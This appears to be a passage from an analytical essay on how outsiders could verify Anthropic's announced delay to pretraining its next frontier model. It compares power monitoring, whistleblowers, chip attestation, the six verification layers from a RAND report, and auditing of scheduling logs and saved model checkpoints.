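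*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve, and Constantin writes that it has already delayed some launches. If the next model comes out late in 2027, the release pause could be the reason, even if pretraining started on time.

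### Electricity, satellite images and contracts

Although a large training run uses a great deal of electricity, a data center's power use wouldn't show whether Anthropic had delayed one. A company that postpones pretraining keeps its chips running on other work because they are too expensive to leave idle. For example, a data center might draw 300 megawatts, 200 of them for chips that were about to start pretraining. If Anthropic uses those chips for post-training, experiments and paying customers during the six-week delay, the site will still draw about 300 megawatts, and its monthly utility bill will look the same as if pretraining had started on schedule.

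Measuring power use more often and closer to the chips would reveal somewhat more. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange data in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while demand from customers is less regular. In the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think such patterns may allow a verifier to tell AI development from deployment, but they consider the method too coarse to tell one kind of development from another. A verifier of Anthropic's delay would need to make that distinction, because the delay allows experiments and post-training but not pretraining the next model.

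Satellite images are even less informative here. They can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which helps in finding undeclared data centers, but not which program is running inside. Anthropic's delay also did not require it to stop construction.

Contracts for chips and cloud services usually run for years, so delaying one training run by six weeks would not alter them. Anthropic would owe much the same for reserved capacity whatever it ran. As a listed company, it must publish accounts, but quarterly or annual totals for research spending would combine pretraining with everything else. Its cloud providers know more, perhaps including how it has connected the chips it rents, but they must keep its information confidential, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are also large shareholders.

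### People who would know

Staff are the most promising source of information available today. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to safety and security work. Many colleagues will know whether they moved, and some of the new job titles will probably appear on public profiles. Anthropic also gives up a lot of capabilities work by moving that many skilled people, so the moves are better evidence of seriousness than the announcement, though they don't show when pretraining starts.

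In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter argued that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. How likely that is depends on how many people know. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's, and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. If 287 people knew that a delay was false and each independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is

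1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

If each person has a 0.1% chance of disclosing a breach, the chance that at least one does falls to 25%. If only ten people knew, and each had a 1% chance of disclosing it, the figure would be 10%. The real chances are not independent, because colleagues own shares in the same company and have the same managers and loyalties. It would be hard to hide the start of training on tens of thousands of chips from a large staff, but only a small group could know that an apparent experiment was really the first part of training the next model.

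Another commenter thought that Anthropic would lose too much trust by faking a pause for very little gain. That is a fair reason to believe Amodei. Since the listing, a false statement could also bring lawsuits from investors. But these deterrents wouldn't help outsiders detect a lie if Anthropic told one. They also don't help with a real pause that would have happened anyway, since employees would have no false statement to report.

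The outside evaluators who Amodei says have begun working inside Anthropic may be best placed to check the delay. If they had access similar to an employee's, as Amodei recommends, they could ask to see the old schedule and the current list of jobs. None of them appears to have published a confirmation of the delay.

### How attestation would work

Technical attestation would give outsiders a record of what the chips did, so they would not have to infer it from release dates or rely on someone speaking out. Several designs exist, but a system for checking a training run would work roughly as follows.

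1. A device in or next to the chips takes the code, the data and saved copies of the model, and calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the input. Nobody can practically reconstruct the model from it.
2. The device adds the time and signs the entry with a secret key that the chips' owner can't read. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software, keeps the owner from running a version that doesn't keep the log. Each entry can also include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry leaves a visible break.
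3. The developer declares what it used the chips for. The declaration can include the model and data in encrypted form.
4. A program that both sides have inspected compares the declaration with the log. It can also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training and check that the results nearly match. This happens on hardware that neither side can secretly control, and the verifier receives only a short answer, such as "pass," without seeing the model.
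5. The verifier adds up the declared work and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. A large gap could mean that the developer left something out.

Checking Anthropic's delay requires the addition in the last step, because the company is claiming that something did not happen. A genuine record of 1,000 permitted jobs doesn't rule out another job that nobody recorded.

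The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Over six weeks, a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips provides 100.8 million chip-hours (hours of work by one chip). If the verifier can account for 97% of them, about 3 million are missing. A pretraining run on half the chips would use 1.2 million a day, so Anthropic could hide about two and a half days of it, but not six weeks. It could instead hide 3,000 chips running for the whole period, a small project by the standards of the leading developers.

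The 14-day wait is much harder to check in this way. A few researchers could get valuable help from a new model while using a tiny share of the company's computing power, well within that missing 3%. Baker and colleagues expect power sensors to fail at this scale for the same reason. They think only features inside the chips, or devices that read the traffic between them, might show every use of a model. The AI Futures Project estimates that this harder-to-verify promise also has the larger effect.

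### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" for verifying compliance with rules on AI. Three are technical and three depend on people. The last column below shows how each applies to Anthropic's delay.

| Layer | Maturity | Main weakness | Use for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips, which sign records of what ran | Versions are on sale, but not secure enough to rely on | Attackers may break them, and fixing flaws could require new chips | Could show which jobs ran, with little room for error |
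| Network taps, which sample the data passing between chips | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and encrypted traffic is unreadable without a key | Could reveal an undeclared run across many chips |
| Sensors for power and other physical signs, combined with repeating parts of the work | Needs research, though it could be added to existing chips | Imprecise, and a developer might fake work that passes the tests | Could show whether the declared jobs account for most of the chips' activity |
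| Whistleblower programs | Usable now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could expose a false delay or a disguised experiment |
| Interviews with staff | Usable now | People may lie convincingly | Could compare engineers' accounts of when the run started |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes | Adversarial, and others can't easily check the findings | Of little use to the public |

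The chips have serious weaknesses. The report cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security chip in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in related technologies from Intel and AMD. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because a developer could attach them to its existing chips, and their makers could design them for security instead of speed. But someone would have to make and install them, perhaps one for every chip if the results had to be precise.

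Layers can support one another. To tamper with a chip's log, a company would need engineers who knew how, and each of them would be another possible whistleblower. But the three layers that depend on people may weaken as AI takes over more of the work and fewer employees know about any given run.

Baker and colleagues had agreements between states in mind. Their verifier has to succeed against a government that is determined to cheat, can build secret data centers and may control the companies that make its chips. The report covers only large uses of computing, defined as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. A leading developer's pretraining run easily meets that definition.

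Much of this applies to one company too. According to the report, the party proving its compliance may be a private institution, and a verifier who wants to confirm a narrower claim can skip some of the checks. To confirm the delay, a verifier needs an honest account of the known clusters and some assurance that Anthropic isn't training the model somewhere else, but doesn't need to test whether the model is dangerous. Invoices from Anthropic's cloud providers would help rule out training elsewhere, and a company is far less able than a state to hide a data center or compromise a chip factory.

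States that sign a treaty agree to inspections, but Anthropic made its promise alone and agreed to no inspections that would specifically cover it. A government might also pay for millions of sensors to catch a rival cheating, while no outsider has a comparable reason to spend that much on checking a six-week delay.

### What has been built so far

Parts of this technology are already in use for simpler tasks. Apple's Private Cloud Compute publishes fingerprints of the software its AI servers run, and iPhones send data only to servers that can prove they are running published software. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that lets customers confirm where their chips are. Neither system would reveal that a company had postponed a training run, because Apple's shows which software handled a request and Nvidia's shows a chip's location.

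In a closer example, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, using security features of this kind for confidential safety evaluations, according to Baker and colleagues. The features let two parties combine secret material, such as a model and a set of test questions, without either seeing the other's. Baker and colleagues also mention an open-source tool that produces a limited form of the signed record described above. These projects show that a developer can prove something about a model without handing it over. A tool for proving what a whole cluster did not do for six weeks would be much more ambitious, and no leading developer appears to have used one.

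### Security and secrecy

Developers have good reasons to be wary of such devices. A network tap reads the data passing between chips, which may include parts of the model, and a hidden flaw in the tap could help a spy steal the weights or disrupt the cluster. This is a particular problem for Anthropic, which delayed pretraining partly to protect its weights better, because installing millions of new devices in a hurry could make the weights less secure.

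Baker and colleagues propose several precautions. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design for the devices, take random samples apart to check that nobody had added anything, and keep the devices off the internet. The developer could also limit how much information leaves the site, since a device that can send out only "pass" or "fail" is of little use for stealing a model of hundreds of gigabytes or more.

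Even the list of jobs is sensitive, because a competitor could learn from it how large Anthropic's training runs are, how often they fail and what the company is trying next. Confidential checks could protect most of this information, but the public would then have to trust the program that performs them, or the experts who inspected that program.

Some proposed chips would go further and block work that breaks the rules. Whoever controlled the approvals could then stop a company's operations, and might abuse that power or lose it to a hacker. A reliable record would be enough to check a promise to wait six weeks, without such a mechanism.

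### Reading the scheduling logs

A much simpler method, available now, is for an auditor to read Anthropic's scheduling logs for November, December and January to see how many chips each job used and when it began and ended. The auditor would need the kind of confidential access that the White House accord's auditors may receive.

Pretraining runs are so large that the auditor could sort the jobs by size and investigate only the biggest. For each, the auditor would ask what it was for, look at the code and question the engineers who ran it. The cloud providers' invoices would show whether the logs covered all the chips Anthropic was renting. Any data centers the company operated itself would need a similar check against their equipment and electricity records.

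The auditor could also find out when training began by tracing the finished model back to its first saved copy. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, partly so that they can restart after a fault. If the January run started from a copy saved in December, the supposed experiment was the beginning of the run. Tracing the copies would take some technical skill but no new hardware.

Anthropic controls the logs, so it could edit them before the auditor arrived. It could reduce that risk by giving an outside party a hash of each day's log at midnight. The hash would reveal nothing about the jobs, but a log altered later would no longer match it. To deceive the auditor, Anthropic would have to falsify the log the same day and keep it consistent with invoices, saved models and the memories of its staff. Anthropic can no longer do this for November, but it could still start before the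 new run begins.

The auditor could publish a short, useful finding that gives the original start date, the actual one, the largest job that ran between them, and the reason the company recorded at the time for changing the date. The auditor could withhold the exact size of that job and state only that it was below an agreed limit. None of this would help a competitor much, since Anthropic has already announced roughly when it will begin training.

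To check the 14-day wait, the auditor would need the records of who used the new model inside the company. These would be hard to interpret because Anthropic's wording distinguishes research by its purpose, and the same request to fix a piece of training code could serve a safety experiment or a capabilities project. The company also decides which models "advance the frontier" and when training has finished, so it could conclude that a model doesn't qualify or start the 14 days early.

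A stricter rule would be easier to check. Anthropic could announce the day the wait begins and block its pretraining and other capabilities research teams, and their AI agents, from using the model until day 15. An auditor could then test the block and search the records for any request that got through. Safety researchers would still have access, so the auditor would also need to check whether they had passed the model's code or ideas to the blocked teams.
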